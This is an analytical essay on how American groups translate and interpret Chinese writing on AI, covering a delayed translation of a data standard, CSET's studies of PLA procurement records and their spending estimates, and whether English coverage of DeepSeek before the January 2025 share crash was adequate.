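# Translation and open-source research on Chinese AI, and whether they close the language gap

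## The language gap and the groups that translate Chinese writing on AI

Most AI development takes place in China and the United States, and much of China's is publicly documented. Ministries post draft rules for comment, standards committees issue technical requirements, state think tanks write long white papers, and company founders give interviews to the technology press. Almost all of this material is in Chinese, which few Western policymakers or AI researchers read.

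A handful of organisations, most of them American, publish translations and analysis of Chinese writing on AI. They work from the original Chinese documents. Their work is called open-source research because it relies on publicly available material. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

The language gap is the shortfall in Western knowledge of Chinese AI that exists because the material is in Chinese. It has three parts: availability, or whether a document has an English version; interpretation, or whether English readers understand what the document is, for example a binding rule or a proposal meant to test reactions; and use, or whether decision-makers read it. A good translation doesn't change policy if no official reads it, and officials who mistake a draft for a law may be worse off than if they had read nothing.

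People sometimes mistake the language gap for secrecy. Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, said around 2020 that people in Washington often call Chinese technology policy unknowable, even though a good deal of it is open to anyone who reads Chinese (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*).

### An uneven exchange

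Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has translated Chinese writing on AI since 2018, gave the standard account of the imbalance in MIT Technology Review. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) relayed his point that most Chinese researchers can read English and that nearly all major Western research is immediately translated into Chinese, "but the reverse is not true". About two years later, in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he called this asymmetry "the whole bet" behind his newsletter. He thought the gap was closing a little, though far less was translated into English than into Chinese. His interviewer had seen the institute's own English reports appear on the Chinese social network Weibo before the institute could finish its official translations.

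Western writing on AI still reaches Chinese readers quickly. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI: "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy", "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", the last by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. An influential account on the messaging platform WeChat summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out. Coverage of his essay probably drew more than a million readers, as did coverage of "AI 2027". Most of the sources (85 per cent) took no position on what they relayed.

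All four essays treat competition between the United States and China as a central theme, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, to "large state entities". The financial outlet Wall Street News translated Amodei's essay almost in full but dropped the paragraph that names the Party as a threat. AI Frontiers attributes most of these cuts to individual editors, because the originals are freely accessible in China and some outlets discussed the subject openly.

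Chinese readers also face a language gap, but theirs lies in interpretation. Someone who reads the Wall Street News version learns what Amodei fears from authoritarian misuse of AI, but not which government he had in mind. For English readers of Chinese material, the first problem is whether a translation exists.

### Who translates, and how

Five American efforts supply much of the public English material on Chinese AI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre founded in 2019, has its own translation team and is also known for its studies of Chinese military purchasing. DigiChina has published translations and commentary on Chinese technology policy since 2017. Interpret: China is a translation archive at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The other two are newsletters, Ding's ChinAI and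 ChinaTalk, which Jordan Schneider runs with a small staff.

Of the five, only CSIS has published a list of criteria for choosing documents. It considers the affiliations and reputation of the author and publisher, how widely others cite the text, and whether it shows the range of a debate. It also considers whether the text gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy, and whether its authors mean it as a signal to audiences at home or abroad. The project has an advisory board of China scholars and former intelligence officers. DigiChina draws on a loose network, which had more than 40 contributors by about 2020, and mostly translates laws, regulations and leaders' speeches. CSET favours government plans, standards and think-tank white papers, and takes requests from the public through a form. ChinaTalk follows the news, and its best-known translation is of an interview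 with the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. Ding translates what he enjoyed reading that week. He favours what he calls "unsexy AI", such as computer vision that spots defects on a production line for knives.

CSET also runs Scout, a tool from its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) that covers more material in less depth. Scout draws on a dozen Chinese outlets and on CSET analysts' own reading. According to ETO's *Documentation*, editors discard articles that only summarise foreign technology or are too vague or redundant to teach an English reader much. A language model drafts a summary of each remaining article, one editor checks it against the Chinese text, and a second editor reviews the result. ETO tells users to use the summaries to find articles and to cite the originals.

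CSET sends at least some of its full-translation work to an outside agency and edits it in-house. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the CIA, according to his CSET biography, and maintains a public glossary of Chinese technical terms, the *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*. Each translation has a headnote describing the document and footnotes on difficult words. CSIS adds short context notes, explaining for instance that a Politburo "collective study session", such as the one on AI in April 2025, can signal what the leadership considers important. DigiChina provides more commentary, through expert forums and topic guides. Ding writes a page with context and key passages, and links to the full text.

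Foundations, technology companies, wealthy individuals and readers fund these groups. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists its donors by size of gift. ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) says that ChinaTalk takes only unrestricted funds and has grown more slowly as a result. In *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, Ding asks readers to tip if they can and gives everyone the same content whether or not they pay.

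| Effort | Who pays | Output | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Craig Falls and Google.org ($1 million or more each in 2025); smaller gifts from Eric Schmidt, the Hewlett Foundation, Apple, Nvidia and others | Full translations, alongside a large research programme | Regular; a plan for AI in education came out on 13 July |
| DigiChina | Mainly the Ford Foundation | More than 80 translations and analyses by about 2020; recently more analysis than translation | Quiet; in June its newest listed item dated from December 2025 |
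| Interpret: China, at CSIS | Carnegie Corporation of New York; the Ford Foundation also helped to start it in 2022 | Translations with context notes; its newest listed commentary dates from April 2024 | Active; it has translated a Xi Jinping speech of 28 April |
| ChinaTalk | Donors who attach no conditions | More than 150 newsletter editions and about 100 podcasts in 2025, for 65,000 subscribers | Frequent, with Chinese AI one subject among several |
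| ChinAI, by Ding | Voluntary reader subscriptions | 365 issues by July 2026 | Close to weekly |

This work depends on a small number of people. One professor writes ChinAI with occasional help, DigiChina has slowed, and ChinaTalk says it lacks the money to hire. At the end of 2025, almost a year after DeepSeek made Chinese AI front-page news, ChinaTalk still counted "only a handful of analysts" working on Chinese technology in English and in public. ChinaTalk was raising funds when it wrote that, but nothing in the table contradicts it.

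Europe does less translation of this kind. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University co-founded DigiChina, and the Leiden Asia Centre has contributed staff and student researchers. The Decoding China Project's free *Decoding China Dictionary* (2025), published by a group of China specialists, explains how Chinese officials use terms such as "responsible" or "people-centred" in international relations. The dictionary helps readers interpret Chinese texts, but most translated AI documents come from American groups.

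### Nineteen months for one draft

On 3 April 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a draft on the data that companies use to pre-train and fine-tune generative AI models, and accepted comments until 2 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, had an English summary online by May. The full English text, CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), followed on 7 November 2025.

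The Chinese authorities had issued the final version of the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, six days before the translation of the draft appeared. CSET noted this in its headnote and added that it had not seen a publicly available full text of the final version. Six weeks later, CSET (2025) repeated the point and criticised the standards body because it now often withholds the full text of new AI standards for months.

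By June 2025, the regulatory news service MLex had on its site the Chinese PDF of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), though an outsider might not have found it there.

The final text differs from the draft in ways that matter for research on how Chinese companies train their models. Under the draft, developers had to identify risky content and record what they found. The final version bars them from training on any source in which a sample check finds more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful material, a category that covers 29 listed risks. The draft already called for several sources for each type of data, and the final version adds that each source must supply at least 1 per cent. A new clause requires developers who use foreign data to mix in a "reasonable proportion"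 of domestic data in the same training batch. The final version also names the drafting organisations, which the draft left blank. They include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

Nineteen months is slow even for CSET. CSET (2023) lists white papers that it translated in under two months and one on AI frameworks that took fifteen. Its recent turnaround times vary similarly. It translated a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing by early March (ETO, *Big wins for Qwen and open-source*, 2026), but took about a year to translate financing measures for technology start-ups from May 2025 (ETO, *OpenClaw takes China by storm*, 2026). Chinese opacity explains why the final data standard was hard to find, but not the wait for the draft, which was on the committee's website the whole time. The draft was delayed because CSET's small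 team had other documents to translate first.

### Why translation is not yet understanding

Even with a perfect English translation of the final standard on the day it came out, an analyst would need to know that the prefix GB/T marks a recommended national standard, not a compulsory one, and notice which clauses use the Chinese word for "shall" and which use the word for "should". A check that fine-tuning data accords with human values is a "should", and the section on evaluation makes it optional. She would also have to ask whether companies comply. In the headnote to CSET's translation of a related final standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the translators doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable amid "cutthroat competition" between Chinese developers.

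Titles are also hard to translate. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The Chinese data standard's own English title uses "security", while CSET's translation uses "safety". Neither is wrong, and CSET explains the ambiguity in a footnote. But an AI researcher who sees "safety" may expect a document about models that malfunction, when much of what the draft counts as a risk is political speech that the Party wants to suppress.

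Tanner Greer and Matt Ellison founded an institution to address the language gap. In *To Rescue China Policy, Knock Down Language Barriers*, a November 2022 article in The National Interest, they argued that Washington had let its Cold War translation service, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, decline just as China became harder to study by other means. Archives had closed, officials had stopped giving interviews, and Chinese security services had broken up the CIA's network of agents, so analysts had to rely on texts. But a text is of little use to readers who cannot judge how much authority its author has or who do not know the history of its slogans. Unless translations explained this context, they warned, they would serve only experts who could already read the Chinese.

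The Center for Strategic Translation publishes documents in Chinese and English with introductory essays, footnotes and a glossary, and planned seminars for journalists, students and government analysts. Its glossary explains, for example, that party leaders use "key core technologies" mostly for technologies that Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise, and mean it as a call to catch up. Without that note, a reader could mistake the phrase for a boast about national strengths. Other terms are also unclear. In *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2024) found the vocabulary of these programmes "vague and often misleading".

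Greer and Ellison were promoting their own venture, but the data standard supports their claim. However, annotation takes time, which lengthens the queue, and it means English readers see the Chinese author's work through an American editor's interpretation.

### Does selection skew the picture?

*The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a 2026 article in the translation journal Babel, compares 335 Chinese texts in the Interpret: China archive with their English versions. The translations are mostly faithful, but the article argues that the archive shifts meaning through its choice of texts and the way it tags and introduces them. Security competition and economic development are the main themes, with bursts of attention to Taiwan and military tension. The translations often preserve the originals' tone of grievance and urgency, which the archive's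 framing can then turn to a different purpose.

The finding covers the whole archive, not just its material on AI. Comparing the chosen texts with their translations can show what the archive is about, but showing that it misrepresents Chinese debate would require a sample of the texts its editors passed over. CSIS tells readers that it selects texts for their relevance to policy, and an archive built that way will naturally be heavy on security.

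The risk lies more in how people use such collections. Someone who reads only translated Politburo speeches and industrial plans will get a picture of China that includes only the state. Ding's newsletter partly corrects this, because he has translated pieces on delivery drivers under pressure from platform algorithms and survey work on public opposition to sharing facial data. But his newsletter is a personal selection too. ETO warns Scout's users against drawing conclusions about China as a whole from the articles it carries, and the same warning would apply to all five efforts.

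### What machine translation changes

Earlier doubts about machine translation have quickly become outdated. In early 2024, ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* carried an essay by a Chinese translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on a sentence from an English abstract, which said there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. Both systems' Chinese translations affirmed the evidence, with some limits, whereas an academic reader would understand the English to mean that the evidence was too weak to support the conclusion. The test was from English into Chinese, and the systems are now several generations old.

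Language models have since become the standard tool. *AI's Talent for Translation Lowers Language Barriers*, a 2025 article in the journal Engineering, reports that 28 research teams entered a leading translation contest in November 2024 and that most of their systems were language models. It attributes the models' accuracy to their better use of context. Such contests test general quality, so they are poor evidence of how well a model translates a Politburo readout or a technical standard.

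Pekingnology, a newsletter by an editor at a Beijing think tank, often has AI write the first draft of a translation, and people then check and correct it. In August 2026, Sinocism, a widely read newsletter on China, published a translation of Li's Chinese newspaper article *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, crediting ChatGPT as the translator and itself as the editor. People whose reputations depend on accuracy evidently find AI drafts good enough to start from, but still check them before publishing.

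Machine translation has made Chinese documents much more available in English. Anyone with the Chinese PDF of the data standard can now get a usable English version within minutes, without waiting for CSET. But the reader has to know that the file exists, where to find it, and that it replaced the draft. Someone who had only the draft would have gotten a fluent translation of a superseded text.

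## What Chinese military purchase records reveal about AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes purchase notices to invite companies to bid. A notice typically gives the name of a project, the unit that wants it and perhaps a price. A single notice is hardly worth translating by itself, but CSET collects thousands of them to look for patterns.

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) used these records to work out what AI the PLA was buying, from whom and for how much. Their findings about products and sellers are fairly reliable, but their spending estimate, which drew press attention, is much less so.

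### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

The study uses 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. A procurement record can be any notice in a purchase, from the first inquiry to the award of a contract. The study relies mainly on awards, which name a winner and are therefore better evidence of a purchase than requests for proposal (RFPs), which only ask suppliers to bid. The collection included 21,086 awards for equipment, including software. Of these, 18,354 were public rather than marked confidential or secret, and they gave details such as the buyer, the winner and the budget.

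Next, the researchers searched the contract titles for 14 keywords, including the Chinese words for "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning". They got 523 matches, but many were irrelevant. For example, "learning" matched military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" matched drilling equipment. After reading the titles and descriptions, they threw out 180 contracts and kept 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

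The 1.9 per cent share depends heavily on what counts as AI. The authors included off-the-shelf drones and "intelligent" power distribution but left out "intelligent" welding. They chose a broad definition because the notices rarely explain how a product works and because Chinese defence engineers often blur the difference between unmanned and autonomous systems. The search would also have missed a contract whose title contained only the Chinese term for "face recognition" or "neural network", because neither term includes any of the 14 keywords. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

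### What the PLA bought, and from whom

Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted the contracts into seven uses and put the remainder under "other".

| Use | Contracts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | "Drone swarm targets" for the Ground Force, about $900,000 |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | A "multilingual intelligent text processing system" |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | An intelligent packaging system for bullets, $275,000 |
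| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | An "internet public opinion AI clustering system" |
| Simulation and training | 22 | A simulation service for the Naval Aviation University |
| Command and control | 15 | Decision-making software for battalions and companies |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | Deep-learning software to detect targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | Processing and testing of an accelerator card |

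To check their sorting, the authors used Elicit, a research assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model. Elicit learned from their labels for some contracts and then labelled the others. At first, its labels matched theirs in 50 per cent of cases. One author reviewed the mismatches, changed some of the labels and ran the tool again, and the figure rose to 62 per cent. Where the labels still differed, the authors kept their own.

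This is a weak check. Agreement rose after an author revised labels in light of Elicit's answers, so the second figure is not independent confirmation. Elicit may have made most of the remaining errors, since GPT-3 was far worse at interpreting text than current models. But there was still disagreement over more than a third of the contracts, so the count for a small category such as target recognition could easily be off by several.

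The lead of vehicles is more certain, because they had almost twice as many contracts as any other use. The paper's conclusion contradicts this with the claim that a plurality of contracts concern information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum, a field that had 29 contracts by the paper's own count.

The low figure for command and control also needs careful interpretation. Chinese strategists expect AI to transform battlefield decisions, yet only 15 contracts dealt with such decisions. The authors think the most important projects are classified, and they supplemented this part of their study with advertisements from companies that claim the PLA as a client, though such claims are weaker evidence than contracts.

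The records are more informative about suppliers. Of the 343 notices, 331 named a winner. The winners were 273 different suppliers, most with a single contract. Of these suppliers, 166 were private companies. Two-thirds of the private companies were founded in 2010 or later, and most had fewer than 50 employees.

Only 22 of the suppliers, or 8 per cent, appeared on US export control and sanctions lists. The best known is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to restrict what American firms may sell to particular organisations. One unlisted company, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, won a contract to supply intelligent sensor equipment to a state-owned aerospace group that the Pentagon designates as a Chinese military company. A business directory describes Zhongtian Yonghua as mainly a distributor of imported instruments, including American ones.

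US officials already refuse, by default, to license security-related goods for a known military user in China, even if the company buying them is unlisted. But this only works when the user is known to be military, and few American exporters would recognise a small Chinese reseller as a military supplier. The award notices give export control officials names to investigate, which is probably the study's most practical result.

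### Where the $1.6 billion comes from

China does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated it in two steps:

- $209 billion (the official defence budget for 2021) × 41 per cent (the share spent on equipment) = about $86 billion
- $86 billion × 1.9 per cent (the share of public contracts related to AI) = about $1.6 billion a year

The equipment share dates from 2017 and the contracts from 2020, which is a small problem. The larger problem is that 1.9 per cent is AI's share of contracts, but the calculation treats it as a share of spending. An order for toilet seats counts as much as an order for a combat drone, and the collection contains both. The second step is valid only if AI's share of spending equals its share of contracts, across a budget that also covers warships and missiles.

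Only 205 of the 343 contracts listed a price. Prices ranged from $1,300 for an alarm system to $3 million for a drone data platform. They averaged $240,000 and totaled about $49 million. If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, the total for the eight months would be about $82 million, or roughly $120 million a year. The published estimate of annual spending is 13 times that. The difference has to come from purchases that the public records do not cover.

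The result also depends on which buyers are counted. Only 3,726 of the public awards came from the PLA's five service branches. Most of the rest came from state-owned defence companies, whose purchases may not come directly out of the PLA's equipment budget. Of the service branches' awards, 188 (5 per cent) related to AI. Using 5 per cent in the same calculation gives $4.3 billion.

Later CSET data confirm that contract counts are a poor guide to spending. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines the PLA's main AI suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Companies that reported no state ownership won more contracts than state-owned companies, but their contracts with known prices totaled $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for the state-owned companies.

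Fedasiuk and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that the most expensive AI projects are probably classified, that their records probably miss the PLA's major programmes, and that much AI money goes into research rather than finished products. They therefore called $1.6 billion a floor. Their reasons show that $49 million is far too low an estimate of total spending, but they don't establish $1.6 billion as a minimum, because nobody outside the Chinese system knows whether AI's share of the hidden spending is higher or lower than 1.9 per cent. Their broader conclusion, that China spends in the low billions of dollars a year, may well be right, but the purchase records can't establish it.

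### Parity with the United States

CSET's summary of the report described the PLA's investment in AI as "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The authors compared a Chinese range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion with American spending on AI of $800 million to $1.3 billion in 2020. The upper Chinese figure came from an earlier CSET study's upper estimate of spending on defence-related AI research in 2018.

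The Chinese contracts include drones and other unmanned vehicles, while the American budget studies list unmanned and autonomous systems separately, at another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion. The paper gives both American figures and explains the difference in an endnote. Together they total $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, well above the Chinese estimate of $1.6 billion and mostly above its $2.7 billion ceiling.

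Alternatively, one can take the 121 vehicle contracts out of the Chinese count, which leaves 222, or 1.2 per cent of the public awards. The same calculation then gives about $1 billion, which is within the American range for AI alone. So the claim of parity holds if one excludes drones and accepts the method behind the Chinese number. With drones included, the United States was probably well ahead.

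Few of these caveats reached the wider public. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* opened by reporting that the PLA appeared to be spending about as much on AI as the American military. A notice on CSET's own website, linking to coverage in the South China Morning Post, went further and said that the Chinese military "could be investing more". The contracts had been translated correctly, but the caveats were lost between one English text and the next, and few readers could check the Chinese records.

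### Later studies of awards and requests

CSET has since published two larger studies, and neither repeats the spending estimate. For the 2025 report, McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They used a much longer keyword list, which does include "face recognition" and "neural network", and also had a language model judge each notice. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

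The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which is close to the figure for 2020. The new collection has almost three times as many contracts per month as the earlier study, but its search also covered data processing and much else, so the two totals do not measure growth. A better comparison uses only the new collection and covers May to December of each year, because records for the first four months of 2023 are missing. In those months the PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, a rise of about 20 per cent (the report gives 16).

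The new data also show that small private firms do not dominate the market. Of the 338 organisations with at least two contracts, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and state-owned enterprises won contracts worth more than four times as much on average. The label "nontraditional" also depends on what companies publish about themselves. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, and iFlytek executives were among its ultimate owners after the split.

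Award notices give little technical detail, so in *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from the same two years. They translated the documents with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese originals as they read. One RFP was for a deepfake system with a library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Others were for software to pick out submarines from sonar data, or to translate Ukrainian documents and English-language video. One order for a security system included more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses.

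An RFP of this kind is good evidence of what a military unit wants, how soon it wants it and which weaknesses it hopes to fix. Many of the RFPs that Probasco and colleagues studied had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which led them to conclude that the PLA was trying out prototypes. But as they acknowledge, an RFP can't show that anyone built the system, that it worked or that troops used it. They also decline to count RFPs by use, because many were too vague to classify or covered several uses. A contract award would show that the military had found a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered. CSET has so far analysed awards and requests in separate reports.

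The difference between a request and a purchase matters when the evidence reaches Congress. In April 2026, days before a House committee took up bills on chip exports, two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, summarised their findings in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They write in one heading that the PLA "is acquiring advanced U.S. chips", but the evidence under it consists of requests, such as one from a PLA laboratory in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China without a licence. They add that their data cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips. The request alone doesn't show whether the laboratory got the processors, so it can't establish whether the export controls are leaking or working.

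Translation is a problem here too. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a military target or simply an object, so *mubiao jiance* can mean either "target detection" or "object detection", an ordinary computer-vision term. Someone reading a machine translation that says "target detection" would not see the ambiguity. Probasco and colleagues warn that some of the space-related RFPs they discuss under targeting may concern only surveillance. They also kept several RFPs that mentioned an "algorithm" without being sure that it involved AI.

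### How the sources are closing

Chinese data suppliers began to restrict foreign access in the spring of 2023. CNKI, the largest database of Chinese academic papers, cut off foreign universities' access to parts of its collection, and the financial data company Wind limited what some overseas clients could see about Chinese firms. That May, The Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said that open-source research by American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions. These studies were probably not the only cause, since Beijing was also widening its counter-espionage law at the time.

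Restrictions on company data affect this research because Fedasiuk and colleagues had used Chinese financial and due-diligence platforms to find out who owned the PLA's suppliers. Without such records, a purchase notice gives a company's name but not who controls it.

CSET now shares less of its source material. In 2021 it put the raw data on contract awards on the code-sharing site GitHub, so anyone who read Chinese could rerun the keyword search or dispute a label. The 2025 report still printed many contract titles in Chinese. The 2026 report quotes RFPs in English and omits references to the individual documents, because the originals are no longer online and the authors consider them sensitive. Readers with questions can write to the authors. The records are in what CSET's *Letter from the Director* calls an "in-house dataset".

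Without the original documents, an outside reader can't check whether the deepfake request was translated accurately, or whether "target" meant only "object" in the Chinese. Readers also can't judge whether the quoted examples are typical, because the report gives no counts. Some caution is reasonable, since a list of documents might show the PLA what to stop publishing. But a second reader of Chinese could help resolve the ambiguities noted in the report, and CSET could share the originals with outside researchers under conditions.

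The restrictions have not stopped researchers from collecting procurement documents. All of the RFPs in the 2026 report date from 2023 and 2024, when access was supposedly tightening, and McFaul and Bresnick describe procurement documents dated as late as 2026. Other researchers can still find such material. In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* drew on a procurement platform that the PLA runs and found dozens of relevant documents from the previous six months. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents for a 2026 story that AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*. Researchers can use independent searches like these to test CSET's general findings, though not to verify a particular quotation.

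## DeepSeek and the case that English coverage is now adequate

Chinese AI companies are much easier to follow from abroad than Chinese military purchasing, because they want users, recruits and recognition. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, is the best-known example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his strategy at length in a Chinese interview, and an English version was online two months before DeepSeek's R1 model set off a crash in American technology shares. English coverage may therefore be adequate, and the people who were surprised may simply not have read it, though coverage that leaves so many people surprised could also be called inadequate.

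### The case for adequacy

Nobody seems to have argued the whole case in print, but it can be pieced together from people who defend parts of it and from the record of what was published. It has four premises: the important documents are public, someone translates them soon enough, specialists explain them, and decision-makers can find the translations and explanations.

Charles Ferguson (2025) is the clearest advocate of the first premise. In a commentary that the Taipei Times (2025) also ran, he wrote that Chinese companies and researchers had been "remarkably open about their progress", publishing papers, releasing their software and talking to American researchers and journalists. He blamed the shock over DeepSeek on the American AI industry's arrogance and short-sightedness. A World Economic Forum article (2025) likewise described the shock as surprising, given how many engineers China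 trains and how much computing infrastructure it has.

The second and third premises rest on groups such as ChinaTalk and DigiChina. The fourth is supported by a good deal of English analysis now addressed directly to Congress. *Two Loops* (USCC 2026), a study from the congressional commission on economic and security relations with China, covers China's strategy for open AI models. A month after it appeared, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified on Chinese AI before a House committee. Legislators can therefore find the material, but this doesn't show that they use it.

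### What readers could learn before the crash

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | The Chinese business outlet Waves publishes its first interview with Liang |
| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V2 model, which starts a price war in China |
| July 2024 | Waves publishes a second interview |
| 27 November 2024 | ChinaTalk publishes an annotated English translation of the second interview |
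| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 27 January 2025 | The chipmaker Nvidia suffers the largest one-day loss in US stock market history up to then |

The translation's date comes from ChinaTalk's archive page. The sell-off wiped about $1 trillion off technology shares, according to the Asia Society (2025).

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch" in its introduction to the translation. At the time, DeepSeek had released only a preview of R1. The preview beat OpenAI's o1 model on several reasoning tests.

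Readers learned that High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, paid for everything and that he had no plans to raise money in the short term. He said his problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, not money. They also learned that V2 cost one yuan per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Liang said this still left a small profit.

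The interview also explained how DeepSeek had cut its costs. A language model stores information about the text it has processed, which takes up a lot of memory. V2 compressed this information using multi-head latent attention, which reduced memory use to 5 to 13 per cent of the usual amount. V2 also used a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each token. R1 has the same kind of design and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

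The translation was less informative about chips. The interviewers said High-Flyer had 10,000 Nvidia A100 processors. ChinaTalk added a "best guess" by Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 newer Hopper chips. Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results. A reader who remembered this would have been slower to conclude in January that Chinese labs no longer needed many chips.

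The translation could not have included V3's training cost, because V3 came out a month later. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million alarmed investors, who compared it with the $100 million that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had given for GPT-4. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson* (2025) that the two numbers measure different things. He attributed the shock to missing context, because American labs keep their training costs private. Investors therefore lacked information about American companies, which translation from Chinese could not have supplied.

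### Which part of the gap failed

English readers could read about DeepSeek before the crash, so availability was not the main problem. ChinaTalk took about four months to translate the interview, which is slow for a fast-moving industry, but readers still had two months to read it before the crash. DeepSeek also wrote its technical papers in English. By July 2024 the Chinese interviewers could already quote praise for the V2 paper from SemiAnalysis's chief analyst and from Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee. The V3 report was online by 27 December, as the law firm Paul Weiss pointed out in a podcast.

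This makes DeepSeek an easy test for the adequacy case, because the company had every reason to make itself understood by foreign engineers. A committee drafting a Chinese data standard or a military unit buying software has no such reason, so good English coverage of DeepSeek is weak evidence that either is covered adequately.

Interpretation partly failed, as the confusion over training costs shows. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, said in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* that people took a week to grasp R1's significance. That matches the delay between its release and the crash.

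The larger failure was not using the information that was available. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, points out that Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek since 2023. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by autumn 2024, yet senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The article blames American intelligence agencies for concentrating on traditional security threats and neglecting commercial technology.

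It also answers the objection that DeepSeek was too hard to pick out among so many companies. It argues that analysts could have started with Hangzhou, because the city offers AI developers up to 250 million yuan ($34 million) a year towards computing costs. This is less persuasive. *Beyond DeepSeek*, DigiChina's assessment of Chinese AI models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), found that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, so the subsidies would have led analysts to the right city but not to this company in particular.

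At least one blog post, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), shared ChinaTalk's translation on 31 December, but there is no public record of which officials or fund managers read it. Investors may also have known about DeepSeek without working out what cheaper models would mean for Nvidia's sales. Institutional Investor called the company "an open secret to many" but also found that R1 had blindsided much of the industry.

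### Was DeepSeek a lucky guess?

After any surprise, someone can find an article that predicted it, so ChinaTalk's prediction would mean little if English-language specialists had said the same about every Chinese lab.

According to the July 2024 interview, DeepSeek was one of seven Chinese start-ups building large models, and Liang expected "two or three" of the other six to survive. ChinaTalk singled out DeepSeek before the event, and the next translation in its series on AI labs, on 9 December, was also about DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's choice was a real success, but it is a single prediction.

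Earlier alarms had also been false. In June 2023, Ding told the magazine Asterisk that Western observers had treated a Chinese model called Wu Dao 2.0 as a sign of China's growing strength (*What We Get Wrong About AI & China*). Its makers released neither a paper nor a version the public could use, and people soon stopped talking about it. Investors who remembered this had some reason to ignore later claims that a Chinese lab was worth watching.

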